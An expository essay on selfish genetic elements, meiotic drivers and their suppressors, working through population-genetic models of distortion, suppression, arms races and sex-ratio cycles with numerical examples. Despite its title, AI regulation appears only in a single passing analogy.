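# Arms races between selfish elements and their suppressors, from genomes and tumours to AI regulation

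## What selfish elements, suppressors and policing are

A selfish genetic element is a stretch of DNA that increases its own transmission to the next generation in a way that harms the rest of the genome. Geneticists have known of examples since at least 1928, when Sergey Gershenson reported an X chromosome in fruit flies that skewed the offspring towards daughters (Ågren and Clark, 2018, *Selfish genetic elements*). For decades most biologists considered such elements curiosities, but they have since found them in most groups of organisms. In many animals and plants, a single kind, the transposable element, makes up 30% to 80% of the genome.

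In many species, other genes have evolved that stop a selfish element from spreading. A suppressor is a gene or mechanism that removes the advantage a selfish element gains, and the term also covers a body's controls over its own cells. Biologists use "cheat" for any gene, cell or organism that gains from a cooperative group while contributing less than its share or harming the group. Policing is any mechanism that removes cheats or takes away what they gain. Regulators of artificial intelligence face a broadly similar problem, because a company can respond to a rule by changing whatever the rule measures.

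Words like "selfish" and "cheat" describe effects here, since DNA has no aims. A selfish element is one whose copies became common because of how it gets into the next generation.

### Fair inheritance and two ways round it

Most animals and plants carry two copies of each chromosome, one from each parent. Meiosis, the cell division that leads to eggs and sperm, puts one of the two copies, picked at random, into each egg or sperm. A parent with one copy of an allele (a version of a gene) therefore has a 50% chance of passing it to each offspring. This is Mendel's law of segregation, and geneticists call meiosis fair when it follows this law.

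Except by chance, an allele that cannot improve its odds against its partner can become more common only by helping the whole organism leave more offspring. Frank (2003), in *Repression of competition and the evolution of cooperation*, likens this to the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose fair rules because none of them knows what place in society they will have.

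Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues (2026), in *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive*, divide the ways round fair inheritance into two: over-replication and biased transmission.

Transposable elements are DNA sequences that over-replicate by copying or moving themselves to new places in the genome. Some copy and paste themselves through an RNA intermediate, while others cut themselves out and reinsert elsewhere. Cut-and-paste elements can still multiply, for instance when the cell repairs the gap by copying the element back in. If a parent carries one element on one chromosome, half of its sperm will carry it. If the element places a second copy on a different chromosome, three-quarters of the sperm will carry at least one copy, and a third copy on yet another chromosome raises this to seven-eighths. Each individual copy still passes to exactly half of the sperm, so the element reaches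 more sperm without breaking Mendel's law.

A meiotic driver, or driver for short, is a selfish genetic element that gets into more than its fair half of the eggs, sperm or spores. In female meiosis, only one of the four products becomes an egg, so a chromosome gains by moving preferentially to the egg's side. In male meiosis, a driver can disable the sperm that lack it, leaving those that carry it to fertilise the eggs. One maize driver reaches roughly 70% to 83% of offspring through the egg, according to Presgraves and colleagues, and one in house mice reaches 90% to 100% through sperm.

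Both routes depend on sex between unrelated partners. In an asexual lineage, a harmful element has no new chromosomes to enter and no partner allele to outcompete. Ågren and Clark point out that it stays in the lineage where it arose, and that lineages without it should outcompete that lineage.

### How a harmful allele can spread

A calculation shows how strong biased transmission can be. If a driver makes up 1% of the copies at its place on the chromosome in 100,000 newly conceived animals, then with random mating about 1,980 animals carry one copy, 10 carry two and 98,010 carry none. If the driver cuts survival by 20% in every animal that has it, 1,584 animals with one copy and 8 with two survive, along with all 98,010 of the others. If the driver also reaches 90% of the eggs and sperm of animals with one copy, and each survivor contributes ten eggs or sperm, 14,336 out of 996,020 contain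 the driver. That is 1.44%, up from 1%. Under fair inheritance, its share would have dropped to 0.80%.

While the driver is rare, nearly every animal that carries it has just one copy. Such an animal is 0.8 times as likely to survive as its neighbours, but it passes the driver on 1.8 times as often as Mendel's law predicts. The driver's frequency therefore grows by a factor of about 1.44 (0.8 × 1.8) each generation. At this transmission rate, the driver could cut survival by up to about 44% and still spread.

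The arithmetic follows a model in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes* (Scott and West, 2019). Continuing the calculation puts the driver at about 65% after twelve generations and above 99% after sixteen. By then almost no rival alleles remain, so the driver no longer has a transmission advantage, and survival across the population is a fifth lower than at the start.

Many real drivers stop short of that, because they do most of their harm to animals with two copies, and those animals become common only as the driver does. In the model in *Mendel's First Law* (Veller 2022), a driver that enters 52.5% of the eggs and sperm of single-copy carriers, and reduces the fitness of two-copy carriers by a tenth, settles at a frequency of one half. The population then keeps both alleles indefinitely, and its average fitness stays 2.5% lower than it would be without the driver.

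### Selection among genes and among cells

In the worked example, animals with one copy of the driver pass it on nine times as often as its partner allele, but carriers do worse than non-carriers. Biologists call this selection at two levels, within and between animals, and the allele's fate depends on both.

Cells inside a body are in a similar position. *Multicellularity in animals* (Howe, Rink and colleagues, 2022) describes an animal as both an individual and a "colony" of cells, whose single-celled ancestors lived and reproduced on their own. The cells in a tissue that divide fastest and die least leave the most descendants, but the animals that leave the most offspring are those whose cells divide only when and where the body needs them.

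Two features of animal development limit competition among cells. An animal starts from one fertilised egg, so its cells form a clone, a group that shares the mutations of the cell it descends from. A skin cell that never reproduces still helps to pass on its own genes by supporting the cells that make eggs and sperm. Many animals also keep those reproductive cells separate from the rest of the body, so a skin or gut cell gains little in the long run from extra divisions. However, Howe and colleagues note that many organisms that can live only as many-celled bodies thrive without either feature, so the two cannot fully explain why cells cooperate.

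As a body ages, new mutations make its cells less alike, and some make a cell divide faster or let it survive signals that would normally kill it. That cell's descendants use space and nutrients that the body's other cells maintain, and give little back. Biologists therefore describe cancer as cheating, and *Cancer across the tree of life*, a review of tumours and tumour-like growths in many kinds of organism, treats it as a breakdown of cooperation among cells. The review counts at least seven separate origins of complex many-celled life, so ways to suppress cheating cells must also have evolved repeatedly. According to *Principles of cooperation across systems*, this suppression has to last only until the body has reached reproductive age.

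The comparison with selfish genes is imperfect because a driver that wins inside its carrier passes to the offspring, whereas a tumour's cells almost always die with the patient. The gene-centred version of the cheating account is also disputed. Bertolaso and Dieli (2017), in *Cancer and intercellular cooperation*, grant that it unifies a great deal, from healthy development to the spread of tumours, but argue that it runs into empirical problems. Cancer cells also cooperate with one another, which is the paradox named in the title of *The paradox of cooperation among selfish cancer cells*. "Cheat" is still a usable name for what a tumour does to a body, but it doesn't explain how tumours arise.

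### Policing and the parliament of genes

Honeybee workers police each other's reproduction. Workers can lay unfertilised eggs that would develop into males, but other workers eat these eggs. The queen mates with many males, so a worker is related by one half to the queen's sons but by little more than a quarter to the sons of her fellow workers. Selection therefore favours workers that remove their sisters' eggs.

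Frank builds a more general model, in which policing benefits the group but lowers the fitness of the individual that does it. If *r* is the relatedness within the group and *c* is the fitness an individual loses by policing, policing can get started only when *r* is less than 1 − *c*. Close relatives restrain themselves anyway, so policing is most beneficial where relatedness is low. When competing lowers an individual's fitness only slightly, stronger policing can select for even more competitive effort, because part of that effort now goes into evading policing. Frank compares such individuals to deep-sea fish, whose high internal pressure harms them only if they are brought to the surface.

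Fair meiosis leaves the outcome to chance, which removes what a cheat could gain. But any allele that biased meiosis would spread, so something must keep it fair. The evolutionary biologist Egbert Leigh proposed an answer in the 1971 book *Adaptation and Diversity*, comparing the genome to a "parliament of genes". A "cabal" of a few genes may benefit from a distortion, while the rest of the genome, the "commonwealth", is harmed.

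When a driver spreads, it benefits itself and the DNA close to it on the same chromosome, which is inherited with it. Genes on other chromosomes don't benefit, because they pass to half the offspring whatever the driver does, and they leave fewer copies if the driver makes those offspring sickly. A mutation in any of these genes that restores fair meiosis will tend to spread. Since these genes vastly outnumber the driver and its neighbours, such a mutation can occur in many places. Leigh supported this argument with a model in which selection favoured a suppressor of a gene that distorts the sex ratio.

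A suppressor gains an immediate and rather narrow benefit, so its spread doesn't require genes to act for the common good. Frank warns that talk of genes' "interests" can mislead. The driver described earlier reaches 90% of offspring and cuts the survival of those that inherit it by 20%. Of the offspring that inherit a given gene on another chromosome of the same parent, 90% also inherit the driver, and their average survival is 82% of normal. If that gene carries a mutation that restores fair meiosis, only half of them inherit the driver, and their average survival rises to 90%. The suppressor spreads because the offspring that inherit it are more likely to survive.

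Veller shows that suppressors can arise not only in distant genes but also close to the driver's position, on the rival chromosome, where selection for them is often stronger. Which source is likelier depends on the strength of drive, the number of chromosomes and whether suppression reduces fitness. If drive is strong and suppression doesn't reduce fitness, a species needs only a few chromosomes for distant genes to be the likelier source, much as Leigh supposed, but it may need many if drive is weak or suppression does reduce fitness.

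Crosses between populations provide some of the best evidence of suppression. A driver can be inactive in one population, where the suppressor is common, and become active again in hybrid offspring that inherit the driver without the suppressor. But Presgraves and colleagues name two apparently ancient drivers, one in mice and one in a fruit fly, for which extensive surveys have found no accepted suppressor, and nobody knows why. Leigh's argument establishes that selection favours suppression, but not whether a suitable mutation will arise or how much it would reduce its carrier's fitness.

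### Escalating arms races and fluctuating selection

When a suppressor removes a driver's advantage, selection favours any mutation that lets the driver evade the suppressor. A driver that escapes then creates selection for a new suppressor. An arms race is the repetition of this cycle, in which each side's adaptation selects for a counter-adaptation in the other.

*Running with the Red Queen* (Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes several patterns of coevolution between opponents, not all of which escalate. The Red Queen hypothesis holds that species must keep evolving just to hold their own against evolving enemies. In an escalating race, success depends on which side has more of something, such as a toxin or resistance to it, and new variants replace old ones. In fluctuating selection, success depends on a match, as between a key and a lock. Parasites that can attack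 the most common type of host do well, so that type declines and a rarer one replaces it. Parasites that match the new type then increase. The same variants rise and fall, and neither side ends up stronger than it began.

Escalating races and fluctuating selection leave different traces in DNA. In a selective sweep, a new variant quickly replaces all others and carries neighbouring DNA with it, leaving a region with unusually little variation. An escalating race should produce a series of sweeps on both sides, each in response to the last. Fluctuating selection tends to preserve several variants side by side, and samples taken over many generations should show old ones becoming common again. If researchers have stored living samples, they can also test opponents from different dates against each other. In an escalating race, later defenders should beat earlier attackers as well as those of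 their own time. Under fluctuating selection, they may do well against one year's attackers and badly against another's.

Some of this evidence is ambiguous. Sweeps also occur in what Brockhurst and colleagues call a chase, where the victim keeps changing in new directions and the exploiter follows, so sweeps alone do not show that either side has grown stronger. Genes for reproduction often evolve quickly, but either drive or competition between males for fertilisation can cause this. The pattern may also change with time. In one experiment, a bacterium and the virus that infects it switched from escalation to fluctuation, apparently because more resistance would have reduced the bacterium's fitness too much.

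For selfish genetic elements, the evidence for escalation is better than the evidence for fluctuating selection. In the fruit fly *Drosophila simulans*, both a driver on the X chromosome and its suppressor on another chromosome show signs of recent sweeps. These sweeps are younger than the genes themselves, so the conflict had already gone beyond its first round. As of 2014, Brockhurst and colleagues knew of no case of fluctuating selection on a selfish element in nature, although theory predicted it. Plants were a likely place to look, because certain mitochondrial genes block pollen production and each of the nuclear genes that restore it works against only some of them. Ågren and Clark later described another candidate, a driver in the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* whose three chromosome types can oscillate in frequency, as in rock-paper-scissors.

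An arms race can also stop. Once a driver has spread to every member of the population or is completely suppressed, it gains nothing more from driving. Unless a mutation gives it a new way to drive, other mutations gradually disable it. Presgraves and colleagues expect genomes to contain many remnants of such drivers.

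## When a suppressor of a selfish gene can spread

Suppression can itself reduce fitness. Silencing a selfish element takes energy, and the silencing machinery sometimes shuts down the wrong gene. Whether a suppressor spreads should therefore depend on how much it reduces fitness compared with the selfish element. Scott and West modelled this comparison, and then let the selfish element evolve as well.

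### The spread of a distorter

Scott and West model elements that gain by pushing some trait of the organism away from the value that would give the organism the most offspring. They call these elements trait distorters. The best-known ones change the sex ratio. In several fruit fly species, males with a certain X chromosome make few working sperm that carry a Y, so they father mostly daughters, and every daughter inherits that X. Genes on most other chromosomes gain nothing from the extra daughters, and they lose when sons are scarce, because each son then leaves more offspring than a daughter does.

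The general version of the model has four quantities:

- *k* is the distortion, or how far the element pushes the trait from the organism's best value.
- *t*(*k*) is the transmission bias. An animal with one copy of the distorter passes it to a share (1 + *t*)/2 of its offspring, so *t* = 0 is fair inheritance and *t* = 1 means that every offspring gets it.
- c_trait(*k*) is the fraction of its offspring that an animal loses because of the distortion.
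- c_sup is the fraction that it loses by running the suppressor.

Stronger distortion increases both transmission and harm, so *t* and c_trait rise with *k*. Suppression reduces fitness by the same amount at every value of *k*, because silencing usually acts before the cell makes the element's protein. The population is large and mates at random, and a single copy of the distorter produces the full distortion.

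Let *p* be the distorter's frequency. A fraction *p*² of animals have two copies and pass the distorter to all their offspring. A fraction 2*p*(1 − *p*) have one copy and pass it to (1 + *t*)/2 of theirs. Both kinds have fitness 1 − c_trait, so in the next generation the frequency is

(1 − c_trait) × [*p*² + *p*(1 − *p*)(1 + *t*)] ÷ average fitness.

While the distorter is rare, *p*² is tiny and average fitness is close to 1. The frequency then grows each generation by a factor of (1 − c_trait)(1 + *t*), which is the same product as the 0.8 × 1.8 of the earlier driver example. This factor is greater than 1 when

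c_trait < *t*(1 − c_trait).

The left side is what the distorter loses because its carriers are less fit, and the right side is what it gains from biased transmission, counting only the offspring those carriers still produce.

A distorter that meets this condition goes to fixation, replacing every alternative allele. As it nears fixation, almost all the remaining alternative alleles are in animals that also carry one distorter. The distortion harms these animals as much as it harms the others, and they pass on the alternative less than half the time, so its frequency is multiplied by 1 − *t* each generation.

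### The spread of a suppressor

Suppose the distorter is fixed and an unlinked suppressor arises by mutation, far enough from the distorter (usually on another chromosome) that the two are inherited independently. One copy of the suppressor silences the distorter completely, and the suppressor is active only in animals that carry the distorter.

At this point every animal has two copies of the distorter, so the transmission bias has no effect, but the trait is still distorted. Ordinary animals have fitness 1 − c_trait and animals with the suppressor have fitness 1 − c_sup. The suppressor's frequency therefore changes each generation by a factor of

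(1 − c_sup) ÷ (1 − c_trait),

and it spreads when c_sup < c_trait. The transmission bias does not appear in this condition. A suppressor spreads from rarity because it repairs the trait, and it would do so however the distorter had become common.

The condition limits the lasting harm a distorter can do. A distorter that reduces fitness by more than c_sup selects for a suppressor, which restores the trait, while a weaker one stays in the population unsuppressed. If suppression reduces an animal's number of offspring by 1%, no single distorter can permanently reduce it by more than that, although the effects of several weak ones at different places in the genome could add up.

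Strong distorters also tend to disappear sooner. Scott and West ran the equations forward, starting with both the distorter and its suppressor rare. A larger transmission bias by itself kept the distorter in the population longer, but the extra harm that came with it made the suppressor spread faster, which usually outweighed the first effect. The exceptions were distorters whose harm hardly increased beyond the point where suppression became worthwhile.

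### Why distorters become stronger

These results suggest that a distorter could last by staying weak. Selection on the distorter generally works against this.

Suppose that a distorter of strength *k* is fixed and unsuppressed, and a slightly stronger version appears by mutation. In an animal with one copy of each, the stronger version sets the trait and also reaches more than half of the offspring, with a bias equal to the difference between the two values of *t*. Call that difference Δ*t*, and call the extra harm Δc. The mutant spreads when

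Δ*t* × (1 − c_trait of the mutant) > Δc.

This is the first condition again, applied to the differences between two distorters. For very small steps it becomes *t*′(1 − c_trait) > c_trait′, where the prime marks the rate at which a quantity rises with *k*. Strength keeps increasing until the two sides are equal:

*t*′(1 − c_trait) = c_trait′.

Scott and West call this strength the target. Weaker mutants cannot bring the population back from it, because in an animal that also has the stronger version, a weaker one leaves the trait just as distorted and is passed to fewer offspring. A large mutation can overshoot the target and stay there. If the trait depends on the average of the two alleles, weaker mutants can spread too, but the balance point is higher because the left side of the equation doubles.

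Stronger distorters are therefore likely to replace a mild one until the harm exceeds c_sup. Each stronger version spreads because it outcompetes the version already present, even though a suppressor will later remove both. Suppression fails to evolve only if it reduces fitness more than the distortion does at the target.

### A worked example

Scott and West illustrate this with *t* = *k*, c_trait = *k*/2 and c_sup = 0.1. A distorter of strength 0.5 is then passed to 75% of the offspring of a carrier with one copy, and every carrier loses a quarter of its offspring. The last two columns of the table show growth factors per generation, so a value above 1 means the gene spreads.

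| Distortion *k* | Share of offspring inheriting the distorter | Fitness of carriers | Rare distorter, no suppressor | Rare suppressor, distorter fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 0.95 | 1.045 | 0.95 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.90 | 1.08 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.75 | 1.125 | 1.20 |
| 0.8 | 90% | 0.60 | 1.08 | 1.50 |
| 1.0 | 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.80 |

The suppressor breaks even where *k*/2 = 0.1, at *k* = 0.2, and spreads at any higher value. To find the target, note that *t* rises by 1 and c_trait by ½ for each unit of *k*, so the equation becomes 1 − *k*/2 = ½, which gives *k* = 1. A distorter that starts at *k* = 0.1 is too mild for a suppressor to spread, but mutation and selection then carry it past 0.2, and a suppressor can spread over the remaining four-fifths of the range. At the target, a suppressor would fail to spread only if it reduced its carriers' offspring by at least half.

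The fourth column peaks at *k* = 0.5, but selection keeps increasing *k* until it reaches 1. The first distorter to enter a population competes with the normal allele, and a strength of 0.5 does best against that allele. Once a distorter is fixed, a slightly stronger mutant competes only with that distorter and always wins. A distorter of strength 1 would gain nothing in a population that had never had a distorter, so it could become common only after weaker versions had spread.

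Scott and West also simulated this case with 2,000 animals, letting distorters and suppressors take any strength between 0 and 1, so that suppression could be partial. On average over 100 runs, both strengths rose at first, and then the distorters disappeared.

### What becomes of the distorter

What happens to a suppressed distorter depends on when the suppressor is active. In the first case, the suppressor acts only in animals that carry the distorter. Once it is common, it lowers the fitness of most animals with the distorter, by 10% in the example, but doesn't affect those without it. The distorter no longer gets extra transmission to make up for this loss, so it declines until it disappears. The suppressor then has nothing to act on and no longer reduces fitness. It stays at whatever intermediate frequency it had reached, so if the same distorter arose again, some animals could already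 silence it.

If the suppressor is always on, every animal that has it loses the 10%, whether or not it also carries the distorter. The suppressor spreads to fixation, and carrying the distorter then makes no difference to fitness or transmission. The distorter can remain in the population unexpressed, and only a cross with a population that lacks the suppressor will reveal it.

Scott and West found the same pattern when they replaced the abstract trait with three specific ones. The first was the sex ratio, distorted by an X chromosome. The second was helping behaviour, increased by a gene that is active only when inherited from the mother. Such a gene can gain if the animal helps relatives on the mother's side more than the rest of its genome would favour. The third was a substance that bacteria release and their neighbours share, with the distorter on a plasmid, a small loop of DNA that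 can pass between cells. In each case, distorters either had little effect or selected for their own suppression.

Most evidence from real populations concerns sex ratios. Scott and West point to wild populations of *Drosophila simulans*, where stronger distortion is associated with stronger suppression. Experimental populations of this fly and of *Drosophila mediopunctata* evolved suppression when they contained a driving X. In some wild populations of *D. simulans*, a driving X became rarer once suppression was complete, as the model predicts for a suppressor that acts only when needed. A suppressor of a different kind of sex-ratio distorter took only about five generations to reach fixation.

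### Suppressors close to the driver

Scott and West's model excludes many drivers, along with transposable elements, because they do not favour a trait value different from the organism's best. For example, Segregation Distorter, a driver in *Drosophila melanogaster*, gains by disrupting the development of rival sperm. Any harm to the fly is a side effect that does not help the driver spread, so selection on both the driver and the rest of the genome should reduce that harm.

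Veller models a driver of this sort, which harms only animals with two copies. It settles at a frequency *p* = δ/*s*, where δ is its transmission bias (Scott and West's *t*) and *s* is the fraction of fitness that two-copy animals lose. In the earlier example, δ was 0.05 and *s* was 0.1, so the driver settled at one half. A suppressor restores fair meiosis but does not help an animal that already has two copies of the driver, so it can gain only by being inherited with the driver less often.

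A suppressor very close to the driver's position does this best. If it arises on the driver's own chromosome, that chromosome is still harmful but no longer drives, so it soon dies out. If it arises on the rival chromosome, which happens with probability 1 − *p*, it is almost always inherited with the harmless allele, so its carriers almost never have two copies of the driver. Their fitness is about 1, while the population average is 1 − *p*²*s*. This gives them an advantage of about *p*²*s*, or 2.5% in the example.

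An unlinked suppressor gains much less. It makes a difference only in parents with one copy of the driver, a fraction 2*p*(1 − *p*) of the population. In those parents it lowers the chance that an offspring inherits both suppressor and driver by δ/2, and each driver avoided raises offspring fitness by *ps* on average. Multiplying these three quantities gives an advantage of *p*²(1 − *p*)δ*s*. The suppressor's association with driver-free offspring partly persists in later generations, which roughly doubles the advantage, to 0.125%.

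Most new mutations, even helpful ones, disappear by chance. The probability that a helpful mutation becomes established is about twice its advantage. For a suppressor at the driver's position, this probability is 2.5%, allowing for the half of such mutations that arise on the wrong chromosome, compared with 0.25% for an unlinked suppressor. In general, the probability for an unlinked suppressor is 2δ times that for a tightly linked one.

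In Veller's ratio, stronger drive shifts the advantage towards unlinked suppressors, even though linked ones sit on the chromosome that the driver beats. At a given driver frequency, a linked suppressor's advantage depends on the harm to animals with two copies of the driver, not on the strength of drive. An unlinked suppressor gains by being separated from the driver, and it gains more when drive is stronger.

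Selection on unlinked genes is weaker, but their greater number makes up for it. In a species with *n* chromosomes of equal size and no crossing over (the exchange of segments between partner chromosomes), most suppressors will be unlinked if *n* is greater than 1 + 1/(2δ). For δ = 0.05, this requires at least twelve chromosomes. A driver that reaches 90% of sperm but only the usual half of eggs has an average δ of 0.4, so three chromosomes are enough. Crossing over lowers these numbers, because genes far from the driver on the same chromosome lose much of the benefit of being linked. Differences in chromosome size raise them.

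Linkage matters even more when suppression itself lowers fitness. In the example, a linked suppressor can spread if it lowers its carriers' fitness by less than 2.5%, but for an unlinked one the limit is 0.125%. A suppressor that lowered fitness by 1% could spread only from the rival chromosome, even though the driver does more harm than that to the population as a whole. In Scott and West's model, a suppressor can spread if c_sup < c_trait, but this condition depends on the suppressor repairing the harm itself. A suppressor that can only help its carriers' offspring avoid the driver needs a far lower c_sup to spread.

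Leigh's majority account is therefore more accurate about which genes would benefit from suppression than about where suppressors come from. When the driver is weak or suppression reduces fitness, a few genes on the rival chromosome may restore fair meiosis more often than the many genes elsewhere in the genome.

Sex chromosomes can be an exception. A suppressor on a driving X would only reduce its own transmission, so where the Y has lost most of its genes or is missing, suppressors have to come from other chromosomes. But in most species with a driving X, researchers have found suppressors both on ordinary chromosomes and on the Y, which competes directly with the driving X for transmission.

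### Whether suppression is cheap

Scott and West's conclusion that distortion will usually be negligible depends on suppressors reducing their carriers' fitness very little. They infer this mainly from how suppressors work. In *D. simulans*, a suppressor called *Nmy* destroys the RNA copied from a driver called *Dox* before the cell can make protein from it, and silencing a single gene this way probably uses little energy. Few researchers have measured how much suppressors reduce fitness.

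*The suppression of a selfish genetic element increases a male's mating success* (Lyth, Betancourt and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a suppressor reduces its carriers' fitness in the fruit fly *Drosophila subobscura*. About 20% of the species' X chromosomes in North Africa drive, and this proportion seems to have been stable for some fifty years. Unsuppressed males with a driving X father almost nothing but daughters. A suppressor exists, but its frequency is only 1% to 5%. Scott and West's model predicts that a suppressor of such a strong distorter should spread quickly if it barely reduces its carriers' fitness, so a hidden reduction in fitness would be an obvious explanation for its rarity.

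The experiment did not find one. When each male had two hours with a single female, 71% of males with a suppressed driver mated, compared with 56% of males with an active driver and 59% of males with an ordinary X. Females that mated with ordinary males produced 66 offspring on average, compared with 58 for males with an active driver and 62 for males with a suppressed driver. The figure for suppressed drivers was not statistically distinguishable from either of the others. The suppressor came from a single Tunisian strain, so other genes in that strain may have made the males more successful.

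The suppressor may be harmful in another way. *A selfish genetic element and its suppressor causes gross damage to testes* (Lyth, Manser and colleagues, 2023) reports that males of the same species with both the driver and the suppressor can have testes of abnormal size or with visible defects. This damage might matter more to males that mate many times than it did in the single matings of the first experiment, but the suppressor's rarity is still unexplained.

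Scott and West's equilibrium model also assumes that suppressors arise readily, though the ancient drivers without a known suppressor give reason to doubt this. It further assumes that when a distorter mutates, the existing suppressor still silences the new version completely and reduces the fitness of the suppressor's carriers by the same amount. Scott and West justify this by the close similarity between the original and mutant DNA sequences, which is reasonable for a mutation that only changes the distorter's strength. But it means that distorters in the model can become stronger or weaker but can never escape the existing suppressor.

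## How much selfish distortion remains over many rounds

A suppressor cannot spread until a mutation creates it, and the distorter is unsuppressed in the meantime. New distorters keep arising elsewhere in the genome, so a population could have an active distorter for much of its history, even if each one was eventually suppressed. Scott and West used what they call dynamics models to calculate how much distortion remains on average.

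### Delay and interval

Let θ be the share of the genome that gains from a given distortion, which Leigh called the "cabal". This share cannot exceed one half, because Scott and West define the organism's interest as that of the majority of its genes. The rest, 1 − θ, is the "commonwealth", where suppressors can arise.

Suppose the genome has γ genes. In each generation, each gene in the cabal has a probability ρ_D of producing a new distorter, and each gene in the commonwealth has a probability ρ_S of producing a suppressor of the current one. A new distorter then arises once every

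interval = 1 ÷ (θγρ_D)

generations, and its suppressor follows after

delay = 1 ÷ ((1 − θ)γρ_S)

generations. The distortion is *k* during the delay and zero from then until the next distorter arises, so over the whole interval

average distortion = *k* × delay ÷ interval = *k*θρ_D ÷ ((1 − θ)ρ_S).

The formula leaves out the time that distorters and suppressors take to spread. This matters little, because a strong driver can take over a population within a few dozen generations, while the wait for a mutation may last many thousands. When Scott and West included the spreading time, their numerical results stayed close to the formula.

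Scott and West estimate θ by counting genes. In human females, the X chromosomes and the genes outside the nucleus would gain from a surplus of daughters, and together make up about 4% of the genome. With *k* = 0.5, θ = 0.04 and equal rates, the average distortion is 0.5 × 0.04 ÷ 0.96, or about 0.02. If γ is a million and both probabilities are one in 100 billion, as in one of their examples, a distorter arises every 2.5 million generations and lasts for about 104,000. The trait is therefore fully distorted 4% of the time and at its best value the other 96%, so hardly any generation has the average level of distortion.

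If suppressors arise ten times more rarely per gene than distorters, the delay grows to about a million generations and the average distortion to 0.21. If they arise 24 times more rarely, the delay lasts the whole interval and the trait is always distorted. A small cabal therefore gives only limited protection against a shortage of suppressors, though a tiny one gives more. The Y chromosome of *Drosophila melanogaster* holds about 0.1% of the fly's genes. For a distorter on it, the same calculation gives an average distortion of 0.0005 with equal rates and 0.005 with suppressors ten times rarer.

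Scott and West set the two rates equal for illustration, so the figure of 0.02 is only as reliable as that assumption. Presgraves and colleagues point out that several known suppressors are altered copies of the drivers they silence, which is one reason to think that suppressors may arise fairly easily.

The formula also applies only to distorters harmful enough for a suppressor to spread. A milder one stays in the population, and its average distortion is *k*. In the previous section's worked example, a distorter with *k* = 0.15 would escape suppression and leave seven times the average distortion of 0.02 calculated here for a distorter of strength 0.5. It probably wouldn't stay that mild, however, since unsuppressed distorters evolved to be stronger in the dynamics models too.

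### Genome size and overlapping distorters

A larger genome has more places where distorters can arise, but γ does not appear in the final formula. Doubling γ halves both the interval and the delay, so the population goes through twice as many periods of distortion, each half as long. A higher mutation rate across the whole genome cancels out for the same reason.

This works only if each distorter is gone before the next arises. The time a suppressor takes to spread and eliminate its target doesn't shrink as the genome grows. If new distorters arise often enough, several will be present at once, and the outcome will depend on how they interact.

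Scott and West simulated overlapping distorters in populations of 2,000 animals, with mutations arriving at random. In each animal, the strongest unsuppressed distorter set the trait. They compared two extremes:

- "High-sophistication" distorters yielded only to their own dedicated suppressors, and surplus distorters in the same animal did relatively little extra harm. Average distortion rose with genome size.
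- "Low-sophistication" distorters were easier to produce by mutation, but every active suppressor also worked against the others at half strength, and surplus distorters were more harmful. Average distortion fell with genome size.

Genome size mattered when the cabal made up half the genome but had little influence when it made up a tenth. Scott and West expect the simple formula to hold for most traits, because the cabals they measured make up less than a tenth of the genome. Letting the distorters' strength evolve also brought the average back towards the formula, because stronger distorters were suppressed faster and so overlapped less.

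Drivers that gain without distorting a trait can arise from more than a small group of genes, because any gene can benefit from killing the sperm or spores that lack it. Such drivers may therefore often overlap. *Modeling the evolution of Schizosaccharomyces pombe populations with multiple killer meiotic drivers* notes that some species carry several unrelated drivers, while others carry families of related ones.

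### Cycles of distorter and suppressor

In the dynamics models, every distorter arises at a place in the genome that has not produced one before. An old distorter can also return if its suppressor has become rare. Rood and Freedberg (2016), in *Intragenomic conflict produces sex ratio dynamics that favor maternal sex ratio distorters*, simulated distorters that pass only from mothers to offspring, as mitochondrial genes and bacteria living inside cells do. Sons cannot pass on such a distorter, so it gains when its carriers produce more daughters. A suppressor in the nucleus restores an even sex ratio.

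The simulated populations held about 1,000 animals. The distorter and the suppressor each lowered a female's reproduction by 5%, 10% or 20%, separately from any effect of the sex ratio. The distorter did so even when suppressed, and the suppressor did so even when it had nothing to suppress.

The distorter and suppressor rose and fell in cycles when the distorter lowered reproduction by 20% and the suppressor lowered it by 5%. The distorter spread first and made males scarce, which favoured the suppressor. Once the suppressor was common, the distorter no longer produced extra daughters but still lowered reproduction, so it declined. The suppressor then lowered reproduction without providing any benefit, so it declined too, and the distorter could spread again.

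This cycle arises partly because the distorter does harm even when silenced and the suppressor does harm even when idle. A silenced distorter that did no harm could linger unexpressed, as it does in Scott and West's model of a suppressor that is always on. If an idle suppressor did no harm, nothing would make it decline after the distorter had gone.

When the suppressor instead lowered reproduction by 20% and the distorter's effect on the sex ratio was small or moderate, the suppressor stayed below 5% and the population remained female-biased. The population also rarely returned to an even sex ratio when there were two distorters that each needed a different suppressor. The two distorters alternated in being common, much as in Scott and West's simulations of overlapping high-sophistication distorters.

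Rood and Freedberg gave each animal a one-in-a-thousand chance per generation of acquiring a distorter, so lost distorters reappeared almost at once. With rarer mutations, a population would presumably spend longer at an even sex ratio between bouts of distortion. The bias also affected competition between populations, because females limit how fast a population can grow. In the standard simulations, with both losses at 10%, populations with a distorter were the better invaders when it made broods between 56% and 84% female. An element can therefore lower the fitness of most genes in its carriers and still help the whole population displace its rivals.

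Chance makes cycles harder to sustain. Tellier, Moreno-Gámez and Stephan (2013), in *Speed of adaptation and genomic footprints of host-parasite coevolution*, modelled a host gene for resistance and a parasite gene for overcoming it. In models with infinitely large populations, all the variants coexist under a wide range of conditions. In finite populations, rare variants often disappeared by chance, and new variants replaced old ones instead of cycling with them. Lasting coexistence required the larger of two population sizes, 10,000, and a substantial loss of fitness from both resistance and infectivity.

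The pace of change was usually about the same in both cases and depended mainly on the supply of mutations. If selfish elements behave like these parasites, we could not tell from rapid turnover of drivers and suppressors whether old variants were returning or new ones were replacing them.

### Drivers that have lasted

Suppressors have appeared very quickly against some drivers. In about two decades, a driver called *Paris* spread through *Drosophila simulans* from southeast Africa as far as Egypt, and suppressors followed it within years. *Ancient gene drives* (Price, Verspoor and Wedell, 2019) contrasts it with *SR*, a driving X chromosome in *Drosophila pseudoobscura* that is more than a million years old. Males with *SR* father only daughters. Researchers looked for suppressors of *SR* in the 1940s, 1970s, 1980s and 2010s and found none. The *t*-haplotype of house mice, the other ancient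 driver without an accepted suppressor, may be over two million years old.

The *t*-haplotype falls outside Scott and West's model because it doesn't gain by shifting a trait. But *SR* is the kind of sex-ratio distorter they had in mind, so it is an exception to their expectation that strong distorters are soon suppressed.

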